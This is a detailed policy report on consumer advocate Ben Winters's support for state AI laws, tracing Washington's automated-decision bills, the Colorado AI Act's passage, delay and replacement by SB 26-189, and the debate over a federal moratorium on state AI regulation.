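# Ben Winters's advocacy for state AI laws such as the Colorado AI Act

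## Winters's early work on state AI bills, 2021 to early 2025

Ben Winters is a lawyer who directs work on artificial intelligence and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of non-profit consumer groups. Since 2021 he has urged state legislatures to regulate automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a flat. Congress has passed no general law on these systems. Colorado passed the first broad state law, the Colorado AI Act, in 2024. Lawmakers in other states have introduced many similar bills but passed few. Winters has supported several of these bills, often while asking for changes, and has opposed at least one.

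Winters came to the subject at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research centre founded in 1994 that works on privacy and civil liberties. He was a fellow there in January 2021, and EPIC (2023) announced his promotion to Senior Counsel two years later. He then worked briefly on harm from algorithms as an Attorney Advisor in the Civil Rights Division of the US Department of Justice, according to *Ben Winters*, a staff biography from the Consumer Federation of America (CFA). He joined CFA in October 2024. CFA was founded in 1968 and, according to its *About CFA*, has nearly 200 member groups, which govern it through their representatives on its board. CFA publishes in its own name and also signs joint letters, so its positions are weaker evidence of Winters's own views than his testimony or his newsletter.

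### Why a rejected renter has trouble using existing law

Suppose a woman applies for a flat. The landlord sends her details to a screening company, whose software gives her a low score based on her credit history and past addresses, and the landlord rents to someone else. In the state bills, the screening company is the developer, because it built the system, and the landlord is the deployer, because he uses it on people. The choice of tenant is a consequential decision, one with a large effect on a person's access to housing, work, credit, insurance, health care, education or similar goods. If the software unlawfully produces worse outcomes for applicants of one race, that is algorithmic discrimination.

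Housing discrimination was illegal long before anyone wrote an AI bill, but the woman would have trouble proving it. She may not know that software scored her. EPIC (2025) told Connecticut lawmakers that residents had no way to know whether companies were using AI in decisions about their jobs, housing or insurance. If she does find out, she still cannot see which facts lowered her score or how other applicants fared. And if her claim depends on what the landlord intended, he can answer, perhaps truthfully, that he only followed the score. Consumer Reports' *House Bill 60* (2025), a letter supporting a New Mexico bill, also argues that civil rights and consumer laws clearly apply to AI products, but that cases are hard to bring when opaque systems stand in for human decision-makers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), opposing the same bill, replied that existing laws already cover many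 AI activities and that new ones should only fill gaps. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a law can cover a case that nobody has the evidence to bring.

The bills of 2024 and 2025 were meant to close that gap. MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) describes their three main duties. Deployers would have to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination and write an impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks. Many of the bills would also require them to tell a person when AI was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision.

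How much those duties are worth to the renter depends on three further terms:

- A private right of action lets harmed people sue for themselves. Without it, they rely on the attorney general.
- An affirmative defence is a set of facts that a company can prove in order to escape liability even if the alleged breach occurred.
- A rebuttable presumption treats a company as having complied unless the other side proves that it did not.

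### Washington State's bill on government systems

Winters's first well-documented appearance for a state AI bill was on 20 January 2021, when he testified to a Washington State Senate committee in favour of SB 5116, sponsored by Senator Bob Hasegawa. The bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Establishing guidelines for government procurement and use of automated decision systems* (2021), required a government agency to write an "algorithmic accountability report" before using an automated decision system. The agency had to name the vendor, describe the data, say whether an independent party had tested the system for bias, and set out possible effects on civil rights and a plan to reduce them. The state's chief information officer would post the report online, take public comments for at least 30 days, and then approve the use, refuse it or change its conditions. People affected would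 get notice in plain language and an appeal to a human within 20 days.

The bill also banned agencies outright from installing AI-enabled profiling in places open to the public, or using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It defined profiling to include software that infers a person's state of mind, character, political affiliation, immigration status or employability from their characteristics. A separate clause barred agencies from letting a system decide a person's legal rights with no human involved.

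In a letter to the committee, EPIC (2021) called the bill "exactly the kind of legislation that should be enacted nationwide". Winters signed the letter with his colleague Caitriona Fitzgerald, and it is the fullest record of his position at the time. They singled out the profiling ban as urgently needed. The bill let an injured person seek a court order against an agency, including the return of a lost benefit. Winters and Fitzgerald also wanted penalties, and expert help to ensure that agencies wrote their reports accurately and in good faith. In one place they overstated the bill, writing that agencies could not use any system that would affect a citizen's legal rights. The ban covered only systems that decided without a human.

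At the hearing, witnesses for the state's sheriffs and police chiefs and for the Internet Association, a trade group, registered as neither for nor against the bill, according to Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2021). They asked what would count as an automated decision system and suggested that polygraphs, DNA analysis and red light cameras might. The question was fair because the bill excluded spreadsheets and calculators but covered any software that would "aid" a decision affecting someone's welfare. The Association of Washington Cities (2022) later opposed the bill more firmly, objecting to the staff time, the unfunded reports and the wider exposure to lawsuits.

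The committee approved a softened version with later deadlines in February 2021, but the legislature then set up a work group instead of passing the bill. Winters and Fitzgerald had warned about this sort of outcome in their letter, describing AI commissions in other states as often inefficient and short of legal authority. Jon Pincus, a technologist who sat on the work group and supported the bill, describes what followed in The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state* (2023). The members agreed on recommendations, including bias monitoring and assessment of new systems before purchase. But when Hasegawa brought back a reduced bill in 2022, the governor's office and the state privacy officer who had run the work group testified against it. A Senate committee scheduled a session on the bill for 7 February 2022 but took no action, and BillTrack50's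 *WA SB5116* lists it as dead from 10 March. Governor Jay Inslee then vetoed money for a simple inventory of the state's systems.

Winters testified again in February 2023 for the successor bill, SB 5356, pointing to similar regulation in California and Colorado. Pincus counts 790 people and organisations who testified or signed in for the bill and 19 against, but the committee let it lapse. Technology trade groups were among the 19, but according to Pincus the decisive opposition came from the state government, which depended on the systems the bill covered. The estimated cost had also risen to $23 million, from a 2021 estimate of $8.5 million over the first two years.

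### The field as Winters described it in January 2025

By the time he reached CFA, the bills had moved on from public agencies to private companies. Winters (2025), in *CFA State AI & Privacy Update # 1*, the first issue of a newsletter dated 15 January, called existing state law "a muddy patchwork with varying quality". Twenty states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, many of them friendlier to industry than to consumers in his view. Only one state, Colorado, had a comprehensive AI law, and he expected its legislature to alter it. He also expected a group of states to introduce bills modelled on one that had failed in Connecticut in 2024. (He wrote that Connecticut's governor had vetoed that bill. MultiState's account is that a threat of a veto stopped it.)

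His own priorities for the year were broader than AI discrimination. He wanted to restrict data brokers and pass privacy laws that limit how much data companies may collect, which would curb surveillance-based advertising. He also wanted disclosure and control of AI's environmental effects, and better laws on fake or non-consensual images, video and audio of people. His last item, "meaningful transparency requirements about all automated systems used", is the only one that bears directly on the rejected renter. He did not list a ban on discriminatory systems or a private right of action, though within two weeks CFA was asking for the latter.

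### The January 2025 hearing and the argument over loopholes

On 27 January 2025, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group held a public session to take comments on a Texas bill (HB 1709), a Connecticut bill (SB 2) and a framework for lawmakers in other states to adapt. EPIC (2025) describes the group as bipartisan, with more than 200 state lawmakers from nearly every state. Speakers at the session had five minutes each, with up to ten more for questions.

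Two days later, Winters wrote in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025) that "the vast majority" of the invited speakers were industry representatives offering ways to weaken the bills. The agenda, Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), only partly supports this. Of the fifteen speakers listed, eight came from companies or trade associations, five from the labour and public interest groups that Winters counted as allies (including his own), and one each from Duke University and the Abundance Institute.

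The only published record of what he told the lawmakers is a short summary in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025). According to the summary, he warned against overbroad exemptions and affirmative defences, and called for transparency, money and staff to enforce the law, and a private right of action. It does not say which clauses he had in mind. Allied groups were more specific, and the renter's case shows how the problem they described would arise.

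A bill might require landlords to assess high-risk systems for bias, notify applicants and explain rejections, but exempt software whose output a person reviews. A landlord could then avoid all three duties by having a clerk glance at each score and press a button, and the applicant would get the same rejection as before. If the exemption instead depends on whether the software changed the outcome, an attorney general has to show what the clerk would have decided without the software. Consumer Reports (2025), in testimony on the Connecticut bill, called that kind of judgement highly subjective even for someone involved in the decision, and cited research that people tend to defer to automated recommendations even when they suspect a malfunction. Bethany Abbate of the Software & Information Industry Association, who spoke in the same session as Winters, shared part of this concern. She warned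 that the Texas exemption for systems with "human oversight" might create unforeseen loopholes.

An affirmative defence applies later, once the system is covered and the breach has happened. A statute might excuse a company that finds and fixes its own violation and follows a recognised risk framework. If a tenant-screening company discovered in June that its score had marked down one group of applicants since January, it could correct the score, file the paperwork and defeat the attorney general's case. The people whom landlords turned away in those months would get nothing under the statute. A rebuttable presumption protects the company less, because the state can still win, but the state has to overcome the presumption. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024) required developers to use reasonable care and presumed that they had done so if they complied with the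 rest of the section.

Connecticut's 2025 bill gave enforcement to the attorney general alone, allowed violators a one-year grace period to correct violations, provided certain affirmative defences and included no private right of action (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). A renter's remedy would therefore depend on whether the attorney general's office had the staff to take up her case, which explains why CFA paired its complaint about defences with a request for enforcement resources. In a joint statement, CFA, the ACLU of Connecticut and seven other groups welcomed the bill as a step forward, but asked lawmakers to remove "unnecessary and overbroad" presumptions and defences and to stop companies from escaping the law by having a human rubber-stamp decisions.

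Businesses have a serious case for such defences. Courts apply the "reasonable care" standard after the event, and a company selling one product in thirty states wants to know beforehand what will satisfy it. A defence tied to a published framework gives the company a list of steps it can budget for and complete. It also removes a reason to avoid testing for bias, since a company that tests without protection may be creating evidence against itself. Leaving enforcement to the attorney general spares firms the expense of defending weak claims. Abbate (2025), in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, sought similar predictability through uniform definitions across states, alignment with the federal government's NIST risk management framework, and a definition of discrimination limited to measurable harm, though she did not argue for affirmative defences by name. The Connecticut business association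 CBIA, in *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills*, called a private right of action for employees in a related bill "dangerous".

The strength of the business case depends on the conditions attached to the defence. A company that had to test properly and repair the harm to earn the defence would gain predictability, and the renter would lose little. But if paperwork alone were enough, she would have roughly the same protection as under the old law. CFA called the defence "overbroad", which leaves room for narrower versions, but did not say in its summary what Winters would have accepted.

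The Texas bill failed on 2 June 2025. The legislature instead passed HB 149, which the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon described in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* as business friendly, with fewer and much narrower obligations for companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* found that lawmakers elsewhere were also turning from broad frameworks to narrower disclosure rules, and that about 9% of the bills it tracked became law.

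### One bill he backed and one he opposed

On 22 February 2025, Winters wrote to New Mexico legislators in support of HB 60. In the letter, Consumer Federation of America's *House Bill 60* (2025), he cited research on racial bias in kidney transplant decisions, health care, hiring and lending, and praised the bill as a "well-tailored compromise" that prohibited the sale and use of systems that cause discrimination and had good tools for enforcement. In his newsletter of the same date, Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025), he rated the bill above Colorado's law and above a measure that Virginia had just passed, which he called "full of loopholes".

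His description of HB 60 may have been too generous. Consumer Reports also supported the bill in a letter that day, but said that it took a "duty of care" approach and that a ban on selling and using discriminatory products would be better. A landlord who discriminates against a renter despite taking reasonable precautions would violate a ban but not a duty of care.

A month later Winters opposed HB 956, a Maryland bill to create a work group that would study AI and advise the legislature. The bill regulated no one, and the dispute was over who would sit on the work group. Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2025), the version of the bill that reached the Senate, had the governor appoint nineteen members: four from the Maryland Technology Council and three each from e-commerce, biotechnology, real estate, health care and education. Consumer, civil rights, privacy and labour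 groups had no seats. Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025), the witness list for the Senate Finance Committee's hearing on 20 March, records Winters as unfavourable, along with witnesses from EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

No written version of his testimony accompanies that entry. He objected to the work group as drafted, judging by a coalition letter of the same day that CFA and EPIC led and that names him as a contact, Consumer Federation of America's *H.B. 956 — Necessary and Commonsense Amendment Request* (2025). The nine groups wrote that they appreciated the bill's intent but feared "an insurmountable bias toward regulation that benefits companies". They asked the Senate to cut one seat from each industry category and add twelve for privacy, labour, civil rights and consumer groups, academics and technologists. CFA's announcement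 of the letter also complained that Maryland was setting up a study when actual regulation was "long overdue".

The Senate largely did what the coalition had asked. The version that Governor Wes Moore signed on 22 April 2025, Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2025), removed one seat from every original category and added three academics and two members each for civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and labour. These were eleven of the twelve seats that the coalition had wanted. It also added three seats for the cybersecurity sector and a veterans' chamber of commerce, so business kept the larger share. The state AFL-CIO and the local group Economic Action Maryland had also asked for amendments, so the changes cannot be credited to the coalition alone. The work group is to report to the legislature every year from July 2026 until the law expires in June 2029, and its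 subjects include the regulation of AI in decisions that significantly affect people's livelihoods.

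## The Colorado AI Act, from passage to replacement, 2024 to 2026

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025. In May 2026 a narrower law, SB 26-189, replaced it without creating a new duty to prevent discrimination. CFA signed a letter in 2024 asking for a stronger law. Winters's name appears later, on July 2026 comments about how the state should apply the replacement.

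### What the 2024 law required

The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer also had to run a risk management programme, write an impact assessment, review each system every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. A deployer that complied with these provisions gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

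Suppose a man applies to an online lender for a car loan. The lender's software gives him a low score, partly because a data broker has attached someone else's unpaid debt to his name, and the lender refuses him. Under the 2024 law, the lender would have had to tell him that software was a substantial factor in the decision, give him the principal reasons for the refusal, let him correct the record, and, if technically feasible, let him appeal to a human.

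The loan applicant could not have sued under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it. The lender would also have had an affirmative defence if it followed a recognised risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations. The digital rights group EFF warned that the presumption of reasonable care might make a discrimination claim harder to prove. If he had applied to a bank instead, he might have had no rights under the act, which treated a bank as fully compliant if regulators examined it under suitable guidance on high-risk systems.

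The bill passed in four weeks, between 10 April and 8 May 2024. Polis signed it with a letter warning that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition, The Colorado Sun reported. He was counting on the February 2026 start date to leave time for improvements. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process "rushed" and said the bill's definition of AI could cover all software. It also expected rejected applicants to appeal every decision they disliked, since they could not tell which ones involved discrimination.

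Some of the industry was content. Workday, a company that sells personnel software, congratulated Polis on the law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, disliked its "very weak enforcement provisions" but thought it as good as he could hope for, given that its origins lay in model legislation from "an HR tech company". (Workday said that it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut, whose bill influenced Colorado's, but not in Colorado.)

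### The coalition's letter of December 2024

In December 2024, two months after Winters arrived, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) joined twelve other labour, consumer and civil rights groups in a letter to the legislature. CFA announced the letter in *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024). Only organisations signed it, and it does not name Winters.

In the letter, Consumer Federation of America and its allies asked lawmakers to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the notices, the impact assessments, the explanation, the appeal and the attorney general's power to write rules. They also wanted to add a good deal:

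- a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems
- explanations that people could act on
- tests of whether a system measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether it might break labour, consumer or other laws
- an end to many exemptions and to "overbroad" presumptions and defences
- a right for consumers and local district attorneys to go to court

The groups gave their reasons in a set of slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. Their main fear was that lawmakers would narrow the law to systems that were the "controlling factor" in a decision. A company could then decide, without telling anyone, that its software was not controlling, and outsiders would not know enough to disagree. The groups pointed to New York City's law on hiring software, which covers only systems that effectively replace or dominate human judgement. Researchers had found that employers almost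 totally ignored it. The example is a good warning, but the groups acknowledged that the New York law also had weak enforcement. It therefore does not show how much of the failure came from the definition.

They wanted a ban instead of a duty of care because other discrimination law already works that way, and because one biased system could affect thousands or millions of people. Under their version, the man refused a car loan could have sued the lender himself. He would have learned, where possible, what he could do to get a different answer next time. The lender would also have had to test whether its score was valid.

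The slides ended with a warning that many provisions industry wanted to change were already compromises, and that the groups would push for changes in the other direction if lawmakers reopened them. This threat was reasonable as long as the 2024 law would stand if lawmakers couldn't agree on changes, but over the next eighteen months the officials who had to carry out the law turned against it.

### The failed amendment and the delay of 2025

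Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the law's main Senate sponsor, tried to amend it near the end of the 2025 session with SB 25-318. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told a Senate committee on 5 May that the bill was "inadequate" and recommended delaying the 2024 law by a year if legislators could not fix it in time. He suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose their use of AI, without writing costly impact assessments. He thought any duty to write assessments should fall on developers, and that small start-ups should be exempt.

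Weiser also said that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. This was a serious problem for the law's supporters because he was the only official who could enforce it. In a joint letter the same month, Polis, Weiser and other officials asked for a delay. SB 25-318 failed, leaving the February 2026 date in place.

Legislators tried again in a special session that August. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025), by the policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, gives an account from the consumer side. Consumer advocates backed SB 25B-004, the AI Sunshine Act, which would have kept protections against algorithmic discrimination while reducing the duties on businesses and state agencies. Industry backed HB 25B-1008. Its text appears to be *Concerning implementing consumer protections in interactions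 with artificial intelligence systems* (Colorado General Assembly), which relied on the state's existing Consumer Protection Act, with claims brought by the attorney general.

Industry objected especially to making developers responsible for the effects of their systems. Rodriguez told the Senate that it had become "impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone", and legislators reduced the Sunshine Act to a bill that only delayed the 2024 law until 30 June 2026. Winters had predicted in January that legislators would change the law, but no comment by him on the delay has been found.

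### The bill on rent-setting software

In May 2025 Winters published an article supporting a different Colorado bill, HB 25-1004, which dealt with software that several landlords share to set rents. In the alleged coordination, competing landlords give one software company private data about their rents and vacancies, and the software recommends a rent to each of them. A landlord who raises the rent alone may lose tenants to the building next door. If that building follows the same software's recommendations, the risk shrinks, and rents can rise together even though the landlords have never spoken. In 2024 the Justice Department and several states, including Colorado, made such allegations against the software company RealPage, which denied them.

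Winters called the bill narrow. It did not cap rents, and each landlord could still raise them independently. Polis vetoed it on 29 May 2025. He agreed that collusion was wrong but feared that the bill would also restrict useful software that involved no collusion and might discourage people from providing rental housing.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

Polis then convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. In March 2026 the group released a draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, that would repeal and replace the 2024 provisions.

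In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law. A December 2025 executive order had directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the department argued that Colorado's violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A company could break the 2024 law through unequal outcomes alone, regardless of intent. Critics of such rules argue that companies will protect themselves by adjusting decisions according to race or sex, which is also discrimination. Defenders can respond that a lender may find and fix an error that mostly affects one group without favouring anyone. Much depends on what "reasonable care" would have led companies to do, which is unknown because no company ever had to comply.

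Enforcement paused because of the suit, and the case was still pending when Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. According to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, the bill was nearly identical to the working group's draft, with one exception. Rodriguez sponsored both the bill and the law it replaced.

### What the new law gives a rejected applicant

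Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a system whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. A lender that uses such a system, for example, must give applicants clear notice, though a prominent link on its website is enough. Within 30 days of refusing an applicant, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to find out what kinds of data it used and where they came from. The applicant can then correct the record of a debt, but cannot demand that the score itself be corrected. The applicant can also ask for reconsideration by a trained person with the power to overrule the software, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

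The law no longer entitles a rejected loan applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal. This matters less for a loan than for a job or an apartment, because federal credit law already entitles the applicant to specific reasons. The lender may combine the federal and state notices if the combined notice satisfies both laws.

He loses more if the score is also biased, for example if it marks down people from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods who repay as reliably as everyone else. Correcting his own file would not reveal this, and SB 26-189 does not require the lender or the developer to look for it. He could still bring a claim under existing discrimination law, but he would have to find the evidence himself, much as the renter did before anyone wrote an AI bill. The new law makes clear that both companies can be liable under state discrimination law, divides fault between them, and generally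 voids contracts that shift the cost of one company's discrimination to the other.

| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | Coalition's demands, December 2024 | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on selling or using discriminatory systems | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessment | Required | Keep, and test validity and other legal risks | Not required |
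| Notice of the system's use | Required | Add what the system measures and how | Required; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after refusal | Principal reasons | Reasons that a person can act on | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | No specific demand | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | Keep, with fewer exceptions | If commercially reasonable |
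| Protection for companies | Presumption of reasonable care; affirmative defence | Remove overbroad versions | Neither; up to 60 days to correct some violations, until 2030 |
| Small companies | Exemption below 50 employees | Narrow the exemption | No exemption by size |
| Banks | Compliant if suitably supervised | Close loopholes generally | No such exemption; combined notices allowed |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Add consumers and district attorneys | Attorney general only |

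The coalition gained on a few points. The replacement law drops the exemptions for small companies and supervised banks, the presumption, and the affirmative defence. But it also drops the duty of care that the presumption qualified, which is not what the groups wanted.

### Why the 2024 law fell

Critics said the law would be expensive, that companies could not tell what it required, and that it would drive investment out of Colorado. The complaint about unclear duties seems the strongest. "Reasonable care" is vague, and the attorney general called the law "problematic". The presumption gave companies a list of steps, but each step, such as an impact assessment for every high-risk system, cost money. Because the law never took effect, nobody knows how much it would have cost or how many employers or start-ups would have left.

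One of the law's sponsors blamed "massive amounts of money" from industry for its defeat. Oduro also describes intensive lobbying by business and technology groups, but gives no figures. Money may well explain why the opposition lasted for two years and reached every negotiation. It seems less likely to be the whole explanation, since Polis stated his objections on the day he signed the law and had also supported the failed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

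Not every consumer advocate opposed the replacement. Adam Fox, deputy director of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, sat on the governor's working group and defended the bill before a legislative committee. Kiowa County Press quotes him crediting "many, many hours of negotiation" for the compromise and acknowledging tradeoffs and concessions. That spring, the 2024 law faced a federal lawsuit, and both the governor and the attorney general had wanted to delay it. An advocate could sensibly have preferred a modest law to another postponement or a defeat in court.

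### Winters's comments and the unfinished rules

SB 26-189 left important details to rules that the attorney general had to adopt by 1 January 2027. On 13 July 2026, Winters and four colleagues from EPIC and the children's group Fairplay signed EPIC, CFA and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026). They argued that because the legislature had already changed the law "significantly to ease burdens on businesses", the state should read the remaining rights broadly. The decisions they wanted covered included layoffs, driver risk scores in car insurance and placement in special education. They also asked the state to say that a human "rubber stamp" would not exempt a decision, and to require disclosures specific enough for people to spot errors.

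The best argument from EPIC, CFA and Fairplay concerned the right to cure, under which a company may get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general sues. The attorney general decides whether a cure is possible, and need not offer the period to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The groups said that a cure would seldom be possible. If a lender wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, another buyer will probably have the house before the 60 days are up. The argument is persuasive for a wrongful refusal, but less so for a missing web link or a badly worded notice. The groups also asked for an expiry date, calling the provision "an unlimited get-out-regulation-free card", but the statute already repeals it on 1 January 2030.

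Two other requests were harder to grant. They wanted "adverse outcome" defined by what the consumer perceives as adverse, but a lender has to know whom to notify before anyone complains. They also asked the attorney general to require risk assessments before companies use these systems. The state's privacy law supported this request, since it already requires assessments for some uses of personal data. But the legislature had just removed impact assessments from the AI law, and a year earlier Weiser had argued against imposing them on deployers.

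The state published draft rules on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October. Under the revision, a system's output was presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption therefore covers a clerk who approves a score after only glancing at it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the rule confused correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons. Reviewers may indeed do so, but the draft let the company rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and the company is the party that has such evidence.

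The draft also required deployers to name the sources of their data. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and asked that deployers name categories of sources instead. The category "data broker" would be little help to the man refused a car loan, because he needs to know which broker has the wrong debt on file.

CFA, EPIC and Fairplay filed further comments on 26 October, the day of the public hearing. EPIC described the draft as a positive step that still let deployers evade responsibility. Business groups wanted more time, and the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" as companies adjusted.

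The law's terms and start date had not changed by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline. The xAI suit leaves some doubt about that date. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement remained suspended, but it is unclear whether the suspension covers the new law. The Federal Trade Commission has also suggested, in a proposed policy statement, that federal law may preempt even the narrower version. If enforcement begins on time, the attorney general will have little extra help. The legislature provided $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

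## The argument that states should act while Congress does not, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, while Colorado legislators were arguing over their law, a US House committee added a moratorium to the federal budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. Winters objected on 12 May in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Dangerous Attempt by the House* (2025), and at more length on 25 June. *Senators, Vote to Remove this Dangerous AI Moratorium* (Winters, 2025) listed state rules that the moratorium would block, including disclosure of AI in hiring and housing decisions, tests for discrimination, limits on personalised pricing and bans on non-consensual sexual images.

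Together the two statements make this argument:

1. AI is already harming people. Companies use it to make decisions about them "without transparency, accountability, or recourse", and it helps with fraud, impersonation and surveillance.
2. Congress has not regulated it.
3. State legislators can, and they need "the ability to innovate in protecting their constituents".
4. If state laws conflict, Congress should settle the matter with a national standard of its own instead of banning state laws.
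5. Congress should therefore drop the moratorium, and not negotiate over it.

Few people dispute that Congress has done little about AI. The harm from AI is real but hard to measure. In *The AI Deception Machine*, for example, Winters (2026) told a Senate committee that the fraud losses Americans reported to the FBI rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to almost $21 billion in 2025. He compared AI to kerosene on an existing fire. But by his own figures, losses had nearly doubled between 2019 and 2021, before most people had heard of generative AI, so other causes must explain part of the rise.

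Past cases support Winters's point about conflicting laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that when Congress has overridden state laws on a new technology, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers feared having to follow differing state labelling laws and asked Congress to step in. Congress wrote strict national rules, which states could enforce but not change. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

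### Was there a patchwork?

Supporters of the moratorium said that companies could not comply with fifty different sets of rules. Winters called this a speculative fear. He wrote that legislators had introduced many bills but that "very few have passed", and that many of those were procedural or supported AI development.

He was right about the content of the laws, though "very few" is an exaggeration. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen dealt with political advertising. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research. Only Colorado passed a broad law with significant duties for developers. States passed another 150 AI-related laws in 2025, according to a Stanford report cited in Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers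 Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). But the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) describes the vast majority of that year's proposals as harmless.

This reply weakens as advocates like Winters succeed. By June 2026, state legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills. Pozza, Scott and Lerman (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*, were already warning companies of "a fragmented compliance landscape".

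In January, Winters had himself called state law a "muddy patchwork" and told readers that the coming laws would be "hard to track". His complaint was that some states protected people badly, while companies objected to following different rules, so this does not quite contradict what he wrote in June. A lender can often satisfy both a weak law and a strong one by following the strong one everywhere. Still, if a full-time specialist finds state bills hard to track, a small company probably does too.

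### States as laboratories

The idea that states should experiment is much older than AI. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a single state should be able to serve as a laboratory and try social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Americans now call the states "laboratories of democracy", where one state can try a law and others can copy it if it works.

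Winters relies on the idea that states are "laboratories of democracy", but he does not use the phrase in his statements on the moratorium. Others do, including Carnegie Endowment (2025), which calls this the states' "canonical role". Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argue that states can act faster than Congress and fit their rules to local needs. The idea also appeals to some opponents of the laws Winters supports. Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Heritage Foundation called the laboratories "key" to America's AI future, but asked Congress to block bills modelled on California's and Colorado's.

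### The case for a national rule

Opponents doubt that a state can experiment with AI law without affecting everyone else. According to the Pelican Institute's *The Great American Patchwork*, companies will not adapt a product to every state and will probably treat California's standard as the national one. Texans would then live under rules written by people they cannot vote out. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer argued that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." R Street complains in *AI Policy Contagion* that bad ideas may spread between states as easily as good ones.

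State laws could also end up protecting the large technology companies that Winters wants to restrain. Those companies can pay lawyers to follow fifty legislatures, but a start-up with ten employees may have to choose between paying a lawyer and hiring another engineer.

There is also a constitutional argument against broad state AI laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read this as a limit on state laws that burden such trade excessively. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states gain no authority to pass sweeping AI laws when Congress fails to act. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published the paper. Its claim about inaction is right, but states regulated housing, lending and employment long before AI, and Perault and Ramaswamy would let states police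 harmful uses of AI within their borders. A law on what a landlord must tell a rejected renter fits that description, but a duty on the company that built the scoring software and sells it in every state is harder to defend.

Finally, Thierer said that allowing a patchwork of state laws during a technological race with China would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot". Sanders and Schneier reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European ones. This is a good answer for the largest AI companies, which compete most directly with China, but a weaker one for start-ups.

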